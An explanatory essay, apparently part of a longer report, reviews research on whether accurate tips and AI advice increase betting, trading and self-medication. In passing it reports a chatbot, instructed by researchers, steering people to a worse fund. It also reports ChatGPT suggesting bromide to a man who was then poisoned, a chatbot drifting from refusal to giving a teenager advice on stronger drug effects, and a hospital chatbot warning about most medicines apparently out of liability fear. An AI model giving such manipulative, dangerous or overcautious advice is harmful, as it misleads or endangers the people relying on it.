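If accurate tips lead people to bet more, winning is the most likely reason. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer showed that people readily see skill in games of chance, a tendency she called the *illusion of control*. In one experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Those who chose their own ticket later wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who were handed one wanted $1.96.

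Early wins strengthen the illusion of skill. Langer and Jane Roth had students predict 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone was told they had guessed half of them correctly. Students whose reported successes came mostly at the start rated their own predictive ability higher, remembered more successes and expected more in future than the other students did.

It is less clear that early wins make people gamble more. The psychiatrist Robert Custer described compulsive gambling as starting with a winning phase, and many problem gamblers recall one. But clinicians don't hear from people who won early and never developed a problem, and people tend to remember events in ways that make a good story. In 2001 Jason Kassinove and Mitchell Schare gave some students a big win early in a slot-machine game, and it had no significant effect on how long they kept playing once the wins stopped.

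Evidence from real betting is also mixed. In 2014 Juemin Xu and Nigel Harvey analysed more than half a million sports bets by 776 online gamblers. People chose safer odds after winning, apparently because they expected their luck to turn, and riskier odds after losing. This goes against the idea that success makes bettors reckless, but safer odds don't reduce the total amount a bettor stakes.

Sports bettors have more reason than lottery players to think they have skill, because knowledge helps predict matches. In a Canadian study from 2004, Michael Cantinotti, Robert Ladouceur and Christian Jacques found that regular bettors predicted ice hockey results better than chance but made no more money than random betting would have, because the odds already reflected what they knew. Their success at predicting results was therefore a misleading guide to whether they should bet.

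Chatbot tips could mislead in the same way, because how often a bettor wins depends more on the odds than on the quality of the advice. At Stake.com's average margin, a favourite at odds of 1.3 wins about 72% of the time. Someone who backs five such favourites has a 19% chance of winning every bet, compared with 3% for five bets that each have a 50% chance, but both lose an average of 6.8p per pound staked. In the World Cup benchmark, Grok won 67% of its bets and Gemini won 63%. A new user would have seen many wins at that tournament, and also at one where favourites won less often than their odds implied.

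Advice might also weaken the illusion of control, since a person who copies a tip has not made the choice himself. But a chatbot user can ask about injuries, reject one pick and add a hunch of his own, so the bet may feel more like his than one copied from a tipster's post. No experiment described here has tested this.

### Does following tips cause gambling problems?

Distorted beliefs about gambling are strongly correlated with gambling problems. In a 2013 review that pooled earlier studies, Adam Goodie and Erica Fortune found that pathological gamblers scored much higher than other people on questionnaires about such beliefs, including the illusion of control. The beliefs may lead to heavy gambling, or heavy gamblers may adopt them to justify their gambling.

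The evidence on tips and promotions is also correlational. In 2016 Sally Gainsbury and colleagues reported that Australians with gambling problems were more likely than other gamblers to have seen betting promotions on social media, and to say that the promotions had made them gamble more. These promotions include bonuses and advertisements as well as tips. People who bet a lot follow more betting accounts, and the platforms then show them more betting posts, so the correlation would appear even if the posts had no effect. Comparing bettors who use AI tips with those who don't would raise the same problem, because the British bettors most likely to use AI are young, and young people may bet differently for other reasons.

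A randomised trial led by researchers at Central Queensland University provides better evidence about cause, though it tested marketing rather than tips. The researchers asked some regular bettors to opt out of bookmakers' emails, texts and app notifications, while others kept receiving them. Over the next two weeks, those asked to opt out placed fewer bets, spent less and reported less harm than the others. So messages that prompt people to bet can increase both how much they bet and the harm they experience.

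A tip can also prompt betting, but a person who asks a chatbot about tonight's match is often already thinking of betting, so the answer may prompt less additional betting than an unexpected text message would. This is less true of a service that sends AI picks to a user's phone every morning, or of a chatbot that ends its answer by offering three more bets.

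## Does better guidance help or hurt people who trade?

Unlike bets with a bookmaker, shares have no built-in loss, so good guidance can make investors richer, for example by pointing them to a fund with lower fees. But if the guidance also leads them to trade more often, the extra trading costs can cancel the gain.

### What the busiest investors earned

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, a 2000 paper by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, examined about 78,000 American households that held accounts with a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. After costs, the households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while those that traded least earned 18.5%. Over six years, $10,000 grows to about $19,100 at the first rate and $27,700 at the second. The two groups earned about the same before costs, so the gap came mostly from the cost of trading rather than from worse choices of shares.

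According to the Los Angeles Times' *More Fuel for the Buy-and-Hold Idea*, these households paid about 3% in commission to buy a share and later sell it, and lost another 1% to the *spread*, the gap between the buying and selling prices. They replaced an average of 75% of their shares each year, so the combined 4% cost them 3% of their money. At the same rate, replacing every share in an account another 1.8 times a year would account for the 7-point gap between the two groups.

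Trading is much cheaper now, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a trader has £10,000, his ideas do no better than the market, and a round trip costs 0.5%. If he turns over the account twice a year, he ends the year £100 behind someone who held an index fund, which owns the shares in a market index. A chatbot then gives him ideas that beat the market by 0.3% each before costs. He now loses 0.2% per round trip, or £40 a year if he trades at the same pace. By the break-even rule, the better ideas leave him worse off than before if he turns over the account more than five times a year. If he turns it over every month, he ends the year £240 behind the index fund.

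Extra trades make money on average if the ideas behind them beat the market by more than 0.5% each. So far there is little evidence that chatbots' share tips are that good. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily recommendations from several language models and found no statistically significant gain over comparable shares. The models recommended too few different shares and chose them mainly by how much media attention the companies received.

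In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, finance professor Bonaparte (2023) objected to its use of Barber and Odean's study. He pointed out that the data came from a single broker and predated commission-free trading, which matters because trading costs produced the busiest households' lower returns. He also argued that people can have good reasons to trade, such as reducing risk or paying for something they need. In a 2023 model, he and his co-authors reproduced these households' low returns without assuming that anyone was irrational. In 2010, they had been unable to do so with either rational or overconfident traders. It is therefore uncertain whether the busiest households were making a mistake, but Bonaparte accepts that they earned less after costs.

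More trading can also coincide with good returns. Fortune (2026) reports that private investors' trading rose by nearly 47% in 2025, to $5.4 trillion, and that their choices beat funds tracking the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100. But these figures cover private investors as a group, so they don't show whether those who traded most did better than the rest, and one good year may be the result of holding riskier shares in a rising market.

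### Copying traders who got lucky

Platforms such as eToro rank their users by return and let anyone copy a successful trader automatically. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2020) tested how these features affect risk-taking. In the experiment, 176 students in Heidelberg chose one of four imaginary assets, each starting at a price of 100, and decided when to sell it within 40 periods. The students knew the odds and could run as many simulations as they liked first. The last column of the table follows from those odds.

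| Asset | Price change each period | Chance of a crash to 50 each period | Average final price if held to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | 100 |
| B | +5% or −4% | None | 122 |
| C | +5.5% or −3% | 1% | 127 |
| D | +10% or −3% | 4% | 118 |

Asset D crashes about four times in five if held to the end, and it pays less on average than B or C, so it suits only someone who enjoys risk.

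Everyone played twice. Before the second round, 80 students received no new information. Another 48 saw a list of those 80 students' first-round choices and profits, with the highest earners at the top. The remaining 48 saw the same list with a "copy" button beside each name. Pressing it gave them whatever that person had earned in the second round.

| Group | Chose D in the second round, or copied someone who had held it |
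|---|---|
| No information | 32% |
| Saw the list | 48% |
| Saw the list and could copy | 65% |

Of the 17 students who pressed the button, 12 copied the top earner and 15 copied someone who had held D. Students who had been more cautious in an earlier lottery task were more likely to copy. The button also seems to have made students less thorough. Among those who had it, 29% looked only at the top five earners and so never saw what happened to people whose asset crashed, compared with 4% of those who saw the list without the button.

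Prices moved at random, so the traders at the top of the list had no skill. They had taken large risks and got lucky. The experiment supports one half of the argument, that seeing others succeed makes people take more risk. It doesn't show that competent advice does harm, because nothing in the list could help anyone predict the next round. If the traders had been skilled, copying them might have raised returns enough to justify the risk.

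The copiers also got a different outcome from the one they intended. The top earner switched to the much safer asset B in the second round, so 12 copiers received the proceeds of B, and the group with the button earned the most on average. At most 44% of that group actually ended up with D. Apesteguia and colleagues judge the decisions by the odds at the time, which is reasonable because a poor choice can turn out well by luck.

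They also cite a 2014 study of real trades on eToro, which did not depend on random prices. Copied trades made a profit more often than other trades, but they gained less when they succeeded and typically lost more when they failed. A user who judges traders by how often they win could easily miss the smaller gains and larger losses.

People now copy portfolios built with language models. *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* (Sikder, 2026) describes a portfolio that finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira and his team started in March, using Anthropic's Claude for research and ideas. They set the strategy and controlled the risk themselves. By early August the portfolio had gained 19%, compared with 12% for the S&P 500, and people copying it had put in about $27 million. A month later the total was $49.4 million. Investment gains account for less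 than $3 million of that increase, so most of it was probably new money.

The team runs seven such portfolios, based on different models, and by July nearly 52,000 people had put about $200 million into them. One of the seven is likely to have a good half-year by chance, and that one will get the press coverage. The figures don't show where the copiers' money came from. Copying may have reduced the risk for people who moved money out of risky trades of their own, but it increased the risk for anyone who took the money from a savings account.

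### Choosing the better of two funds

Advice has a clearer benefit when one option is better whatever the market does. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, three economists at the University of Bayreuth, gave 2,100 people such a choice online. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

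If someone invests *x* units each period, the final value is proportional to

(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

For *x* = 40, this gives 38 × 0.91 = 34.6 for Fund A and 34 × 0.97 = 33.0 for Fund B, so A pays about 5% more. For *x* = 90, B pays nearly 2% more. The two funds pay the same at about 67 units, and index movements don't change that point because they multiply both results equally.

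Among participants who received no advice, 64% chose the better fund. Other participants could talk to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or to a human adviser, who was also a participant. The researchers randomly instructed the chatbot, or paid the human adviser, to promote one of the funds. The table shows how many people chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
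|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |

The chatbot helped participants a great deal when it promoted the better fund, and hurt them slightly more than that when it promoted the worse one. People who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, might profit from their choice, but knowing this made no detectable difference. Most participants evidently couldn't tell good advice from bad, even though they could have worked out which fund was better from the fees.

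These figures imply that the neutral chatbot would have to promote the better fund more than about 56% of the time for people to choose better with it than without it. An honest chatbot should easily exceed that rate on this task, since the model was right 99% of the time when simply asked which fund was better. The threshold might also be lower for honest mistakes, because here the chatbot had instructions to argue for the worse fund.

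This is strong evidence that accurate advice can reduce harm, but participants had to decide how much to invest before they saw the exact fees or spoke to an adviser, so the advice could change only which fund they chose. Greubel and colleagues designed it this way so that one fund would be clearly better for each person, but it means the experiment can't show whether someone who trusted the chatbot would have invested more.

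### What to trade and whether to trade

If a user asks a chatbot what to trade, its advice improves a trade he has already decided to make, but if he asks whether to trade, it can tell him not to. Suppose he asks every morning which share to buy, and the chatbot always names the best of the ones he is considering. If he puts a tenth of his account into each pick and sells an old one to pay for it, he turns over the account 25 times in 250 trading days. At 0.5% per round trip, that costs him about an eighth of his money. If he had asked whether to change anything, a competent answer on most days would have been no.

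Automated investment advice, known as *robo-advice*, can help or hurt people who trade. In 2019 Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied a tool that an Indian broker offered its clients, which recommended a portfolio and let them place the necessary trades. Clients who had held fewer than five stocks became more diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those who had held more than ten stocks gained little diversification and traded more, with no improvement in average performance.

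The tool thus helped people who had an obvious problem to fix and gave the others more reasons to trade. It also reduced some common mistakes in both groups, such as selling winning shares too early and holding on to losing ones. But clients chose whether to use it, so some of the extra trading may have come from people who already planned to trade more.

Guidance can also reduce trading by helping people ignore unimportant news. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) gave three experienced investors daily market digests written either by journalists or by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The investors picked only shares whose next move they felt confident about. GPT-4o's digests came in two versions, one covering shares selected from market data and the other covering shares that professional commentators had mentioned. The figures are averages for the three investors.

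| Digest | Journalists | Model, market data | Model, experts' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning: trades | 4.05 | 2.73 | 3.59 |
| Morning: correct predictions | 37% | 46% | 46% |
| End of day: trades | 3.64 | 3.93 | 3.70 |
| End of day: correct predictions | 47% | 58% | 55% |

When people read the model's morning digests, they made fewer trades but more correct ones. With the end-of-day digests, trades rose by 2 to 8%, but accuracy improved enough that wrong trades still fell, from about 1.9 to 1.7. Huang and colleagues suggest that journalists mention many companies without saying which matter most, while the model's morning digests are more selective.

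Three investors are too few to support a general conclusion, and they had none of their own money at risk. The researchers also paid them bonuses for a high success rate, which gave them a reason to skip doubtful trades. Someone trading for excitement, or hoping to get rich quickly, may be less selective.

### What happened when ChatGPT went down

ChatGPT outages provide some of the best evidence on how AI affects how much people trade. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, the accounting researcher Xiaoxue He (2026) examined 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each share, she compared trading during the outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%.

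Because the outages were unexpected, the drop was probably due to losing ChatGPT. This suggests that access to ChatGPT raises private investors' trading volume by about 6%. By the break-even rule, access leaves them worse off only if it reduces their average loss per pound traded by less than about 6%. But the 6% rise in volume is an average across all private investors, including those who never use ChatGPT. If ChatGPT users accounted for 40% of the volume, their own trading fell by about 14% during the outages, and their loss per pound would have to be about 14% lower with ChatGPT for them to break even.

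The estimate could be too high or too low. Some people may have postponed their trades until ChatGPT came back, which would make its effect on total trading smaller than estimated. Others may have switched to a rival chatbot, which would make the effect of AI as a whole larger. The data also don't identify individual accounts, so they can't show whether the people who placed the extra trades made or lost money on them.

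The evidence on the quality of those trades is mixed. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall further in the few minutes after private investors sold heavily, then recover over several days. Xiaoxue He interprets this as shared overreaction, with many people getting similar answers and selling together. The pattern was much less clear for buying.

WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes more encouraging research. After ChatGPT's release, private investors' trades began to follow the same AI-derived signals as the trades of short sellers, who bet on falling prices and are often professionals. The trades became less similar during outages too. But trading more like a professional does not guarantee a profit, especially for someone who pays higher costs or acts later.

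*Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) reports that total trading on the New York Stock Exchange also fell by roughly 6% during eight outages in 2023. The figure comes from *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), which found that AI-assisted trading helped prices reflect companies' long-run prospects. More informative prices benefit the market as a whole, but the private investors whose trades contribute to them can still lose money.

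The effect may also depend on where people encounter AI. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, found that AI-written material improved market quality on Seeking Alpha, an investment site that curates its articles. On WallStreetBets, an unmoderated Reddit forum, it prompted more discussion and more trading unrelated to companies' value.

More accurate answers may lead people to use AI more. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.7 million questions about shares that people asked a large Chinese AI platform in the first half of 2024. In an earlier version of the study, Li, Wu and their co-authors reported that users who received more accurate trading signals were more likely to continue using the platform. This is only a correlation, which could arise because skilled investors ask better questions and also find the platform more useful. In a survey of 2,175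 private investors, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) found that more sophisticated investors made better use of AI's strengths.

### When a good start breeds overconfidence

In 2001 Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean published a model of how success can make traders overconfident. A new trader doesn't know how skilled he is and has to judge from his results, but he takes too much credit when he is right. Early in his career, a run of success makes him overestimate himself, trade too much and earn less than he could. With experience, he usually judges his ability more accurately.

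A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose skilled traders are right 60% of the time, unskilled ones are right 50% of the time, and a beginner thinks he is equally likely to be either. After five correct trades out of ten, which is no better than chance, he should put the probability that he is skilled at 45%. If he gives each success one and a half times the weight it deserves as evidence of skill, he puts it at 86%.

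Accurate trading advice makes a good start more common, just as better betting tips produce more winning runs. Those extra successes come from the advice, but a user who credits himself for them may start trading without it, or increase his stakes because he believes he has a skill he lacks. Laboratory experiments suggest that a back-and-forth with an AI tool makes this more likely. The exchange made investors more confident in their own ability and more willing to invest, even though they processed the information less well.

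Brokers have also begun to make trading ideas easier to act on. Sikder reports that at least ten brokers and trading-platform providers connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, with varying authority to trade. An overconfident user of such an agent may no longer have to stop and place each order himself.

### When a chatbot replaces a professional

Pawan Jain, a finance professor, illustrates his Live Science argument about fluent mistakes with an imaginary retiree called Suzy. At 63 she asks a chatbot when to claim her state pension and how to reduce her tax. It gives a clear, confident answer, so she never calls a financial planner. But she may never find out if the answer overlooks her younger husband's poor health, which could change the best time to claim, or a tax move that raises her health insurance premiums two years later.

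A more accurate chatbot would make fewer of these mistakes, but it might also persuade more people that they don't need a planner. The danger is greatest for rare decisions that are hard to reverse, because dozens of good answers to routine questions give a user little evidence of how well the chatbot handles unusual ones. Jain's own research on a robo-advice platform in India found that sign-ups rose when markets were volatile, which is when a mistake can be especially expensive. It did not measure whether those users would otherwise have seen an adviser.

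Professional advice is not always better, either. Greubel and colleagues cite evidence that insurance agents working on commission recommended products that were worse for the customer in every respect, and that some financial advisers put their own money into the same expensive funds they recommended to clients. Replacing such an adviser with an accurate chatbot could save someone a lot of money. An investor with a few thousand pounds may never have considered paying for advice, in which case the chatbot isn't replacing a professional.

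## Does accurate drug information make self-medication safer?

A dangerous dose can kill someone or permanently damage an organ before he has seen enough results to learn how far to trust his adviser, whereas an investor who loses money on a bad tip can try again. A warning that prevents one such mistake can therefore outweigh the harm from a good deal of extra self-medication.

The break-even rule still applies, but drugs differ from bets in both exposure and harm per unit. A bettor can raise his stake tenfold in an evening, while pain, habit, cost and the body's limits hold down the number of tablets most people take. Good information can also make each dose much safer. Suppose each dose of a drug carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and someone takes 50 doses a year. His yearly risk is about 1 in 200. If better information makes each dose four times safer, his yearly risk falls to about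 1 in 800, and he would have to take 200 doses a year to bring it back to 1 in 200.

If the information persuades someone to start taking a drug, any harm from the drug is harm they would otherwise have avoided, as with people who take up vaping without ever having smoked. Danger also tends to rise steeply above a certain dose, so a user who learns that he is well below it may take a little more each time until he has no safety margin left.

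Reassurance can delay a visit to a doctor, which can do harm even if nobody takes an extra dose. Suppose 100 people have symptoms of a dangerous illness, and 30 of them would wait too long if they relied on their own judgement. If 20 people trust a poor chatbot that wrongly reassures 40% of those who trust it, 32 of the 100 wait too long. If 90 people trust a better chatbot that wrongly reassures only 35%, 34 or 35 wait too long. The more accurate chatbot does more harm because more people follow it and it is still worse than their own judgement. Once its error rate drops below 30%, more trust means fewer delays.

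### Did naloxone encourage riskier drug use?

The most heated debate about risk compensation among drug users is over naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. US states passed laws widening access to it at different times. Doleac and Mukherjee (2022) used this timing as a natural experiment in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*. They found that the laws increased opioid-related emergency room visits and thefts but did not measurably reduce deaths.

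Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard* quotes Doleac and Mukherjee's explanation that each use became less risky, but the number of uses rose enough to cancel the benefit. This restates the break-even rule, with an offset of 100%. An earlier version of their research, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), reported a 14% rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest, which would put the offset there above 100%. The abstract of the 2022 version omits that figure.

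One objection is that naloxone laws can't have made many people reckless if they gave few extra people naloxone. Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, said in CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018) that passing a law does not mean people have the drug. The specialists in *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws* expected laws that work through pharmacies to have only modest effects on deaths, because of the price, the stigma, and because community programmes are better at reaching the people most at risk.

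Emergency visits are also a doubtful measure of risky use, because they can rise even if nobody changes how they take drugs. Someone who would once have died at home now survives and goes to hospital, and may overdose again later. Doleac and Mukherjee recognised that saving users' lives could raise opioid use, but this is very different from encouraging risk.

The most damaging criticism is in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, where Alexeev (2026) argues that Doleac and Mukherjee used wrong dates for some laws, that nobody can verify the origin of their Google search data, and that their statistical tests are invalid. After correcting these problems, he found that the laws did not increase opioid admissions to emergency rooms. He told Filter that the result was "a very precise zero" (*Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*). His correction removes much of the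 evidence for riskier use, but it doesn't show that the laws saved lives, because he measured admissions rather than deaths.

Other research suggests that naloxone saves lives when people can get it. In 2013 Alexander Walley and colleagues found that opioid overdose death rates were 27 to 46% lower in Massachusetts communities that had trained people to use naloxone than in those that had not. In 2019 Rahi Abouk, Rosalie Liccardo Pacula and David Powell compared strong access laws with weak ones. Where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, deaths fell by about a quarter in the second year and a third in later years, while non-fatal emergency visits rose by 15%. Weaker laws made no clear difference. The rise in visits is consistent with more people surviving overdoses, though it could also include some increase in risky use.

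Studies of individual users have had similar results. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* followed people who inject drugs in Melbourne and found no increase in how often they injected after the training. In the interviews for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, people who use opioids all said that naloxone had not changed their own use, although some thought it might tempt others. People may not notice such a change, or admit to it. But those who had been revived with naloxone described severe withdrawal, which one called the worst pain of their life. That gives users a strong reason not to rely on naloxone.

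So the offset for naloxone is probably well below 100%. This is reassuring about emergency information, such as how to recognise an overdose, but less so about advice on taking drugs. Naloxone limits the harm after something has gone wrong, like the padded dashboard in the car studies. A chatbot's advice on getting a stronger or longer effect is closer to better brakes, which a driver can use to go faster.

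### Testing the drug, or testing the user

Drug-checking services are closer to what a chatbot offers, because they supply only information. Users hand over a sample, and chemists tell them what is in it. Fiona Measham studied the first such service at a British festival, in 2016, and found that about one in five samples was not what the buyer thought it was. About one in five users handed over more drugs for disposal, and another one in six reported cutting down.

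A bad test result gives people a reason to take less, while a good one may make them more relaxed. Suppose 100 people each plan to take one dose, and tests show that 20 of them have something other than what they paid for. If 12 of those 20 throw it away, the 80 with good results would have to take 15% more on average to bring the total back to 100 doses. Even then, total harm would probably be lower, because the 12 discarded doses were among the most dangerous.

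A 2019 study by Nicholas Peiper and colleagues found both reactions among 125 people in North Carolina who inject drugs and had received test strips for fentanyl, a very strong opioid that often contaminates other drugs. With the strips, 77% felt safer from overdose, the feeling that risk compensation starts from. But 43% changed how they used drugs, and the odds of a change were five times higher after a positive result than after a negative one. People seem to have responded mostly to the specific warning rather than to the general sense of safety.

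It is much less clear whether checking prevents injuries. Nazlee Maghsoudi and colleagues reviewed 90 studies in 2022 and found that people often reported discarding drugs or taking less after an unexpected result, but found little evidence about overdoses or deaths. A service that publishes warnings about a bad batch also protects people who never had anything tested, so comparing its clients with other users could miss part of the benefit.

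Anabolic steroids taken to build muscle are a harder problem, because each dose usually does no visible harm while damage to the heart may build up for years. In a 2024 Danish study, men who had tested positive for steroids at gyms died at nearly three times the rate of similar men. Some doctors offer steroid users blood tests and heart checks without requiring them to stop. In the Netherlands, Diederik Smit, Willem de Ronde and colleagues followed 100 men through steroid courses the men had chosen themselves, and found that most of the side effects they measured faded afterward.

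That study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether medical attention made the men safer or more willing to start another course. In 2019, Geoff Bates and colleagues reviewed research on treating steroid users and found mostly case reports. A doctor who finds dangerously high blood pressure can persuade a man to stop, but a normal blood test can encourage him to continue, even though it reveals little about slow damage to his heart. Researchers have measured neither the change in steroid use nor the change in injury well enough to calculate an offset.

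### An expert chatbot in ordinary hands

The best AI systems now diagnose written cases more accurately than many doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its system, MAI-DxO, solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Specialists would normally handle the hard cases, so the first comparison overstates the system's advantage. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

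MAI-DxO could also obtain examination findings and order tests. Someone asking a chatbot about a headache at home can't run a scan, and the model has only the information he thinks to type.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the answers. The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in these situations and say what might be wrong and where they should seek help, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever sources it liked, mostly search engines and the health service's website.

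| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | No clear difference from people using a model |

People who used a chatbot were worse at identifying the condition than people who didn't, even though the models almost always identified it correctly on their own.

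Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, participants began by giving only part of the relevant information. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, of which about a third were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

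Participants were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain may describe them better, or leave out more because of fear. The trial also did not ask about medicines or doses. Still, it exposes a gap in the simple version of the argument that accuracy raises harm, which assumes that users receive accurate answers and become bolder as a result. In this trial, participants received little of that accuracy. If a chatbot's reputation for medical skill leads people to trust it, they could self-medicate more without choosing safer doses.

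### Do newer models close the gap?

The Oxford trial used models from 2024. Tests of newer models suggest they are good at spotting emergencies, but these tests used written messages or simulated patients instead of members of the public, which made the task much easier.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, played down 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from 64 answers about four cases, each in 16 versions. The original test also required the model to choose one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models from early 2026 the original study's 60 cases in different formats, keeping the medical facts the same.

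| Format | Correct on all 60 cases | Emergencies played down (four cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| A patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| A patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

The failures among the free answers are less alarming than they look, because in every one the model had told the patient to see a doctor the same day rather than go to the emergency department at once. Many answers also told the patient to go immediately if a further check or symptom pointed to danger, but a test with a single message can't score that advice. The advice is sensible if people do the check, though the Oxford participants had difficulty using what a model told them, which suggests that some people wouldn't.

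*Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven models on 1,000 published cases, giving them either a written description or a simulated patient to question. The models were less accurate when they had to ask questions, and the best was 32.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst. Two chatbots with similar medical knowledge may therefore differ a lot in how safely they can advise someone who doesn't mention that he takes another medicine.

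Developers can design chatbots to ask better questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions that led people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. The study offered them to 5,960 American adults through a Google app. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more complete and better suited to the patient, and users more often felt prepared and confident. All three versions were similarly safe. The study measured how people felt straight after the conversation, not whether they got better care, but it suggests that AI can be used to bring people to a doctor instead of replacing one.

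### What patients did after asking a chatbot

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that the experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice or seek care relied largely on what people said they intended to do rather than on their observed behavior. An experiment at a Chinese public hospital is therefore especially useful. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, in a study covering more than 10,000 visits.

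The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues link this difference to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a drug than over an unnecessary test.

Patients' treatment changed in the same direction. Access to the chatbot cut the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effects on users are larger, with a 27-point drop for prescriptions and a 16-point rise for tests. Total spending did not change, and patients showed no sign of worse health in the short term.

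This is some of the best evidence that advice can reduce exposure, and it goes against the prediction that people who consult AI will take more drugs. But it concerns prescriptions, which a doctor still had to write, rather than drugs people chose to take on their own. The chatbot also warned about most medicines, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of one that accurately separates necessary drugs from unnecessary ones. Some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Patients with access to the chatbot also said they were less likely to follow their doctor's advice, and doctors noticed this too. That may be an improvement for someone with a cold who wants antibiotics, but it could be fatal for someone whose medicine prevents seizures.

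### Four cases of harm

Reports of poisonings and deaths help show how chatbot advice can hurt people, but not how often it does. The news rarely covers people who avoided a dangerous mistake because of a warning. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's count that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week.

In the best-documented case, a 60-year-old man worried about table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He replaced the salt with sodium bromide for three months, then arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors diagnosed bromism, a form of poisoning common a century ago, and described it in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

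The poisoning is a medical finding, but the advice behind it is less certain because the doctors could not verify the man's conversation, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer might have been accurate for a chemist, but it was dangerous for a man planning his meals. Advice that doesn't suit the question is not competent, and a better answer would probably have prevented the harm. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI referred the publication to its terms, which few users will have read and which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition.

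The death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian student, is more complicated. In CINA Radio's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026), his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, says that he trusted ChatGPT like a friend and that it had told him the mix of drugs that killed him was safe. If so, the last answer was wrong. But SFGate, which saw conversations she provided, reported in January 2026 that the chatbot had at first refused to discuss drug use and over about 18 months began giving him personal advice, including how to get stronger effects. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it designs its models to handle such requests safely and to encourage people to seek help.

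Those earlier answers may have mattered as much as the last one. Each time he followed the advice and came to no harm, he had more reason to believe the next answer, like the students who saw four correct coin-flip predictions. Some of the advice may have reduced the risk on a given night while making drug use seem manageable. We can't tell from the conversations how much he would have taken without the chatbot, and his mother's account of its role is still an allegation.

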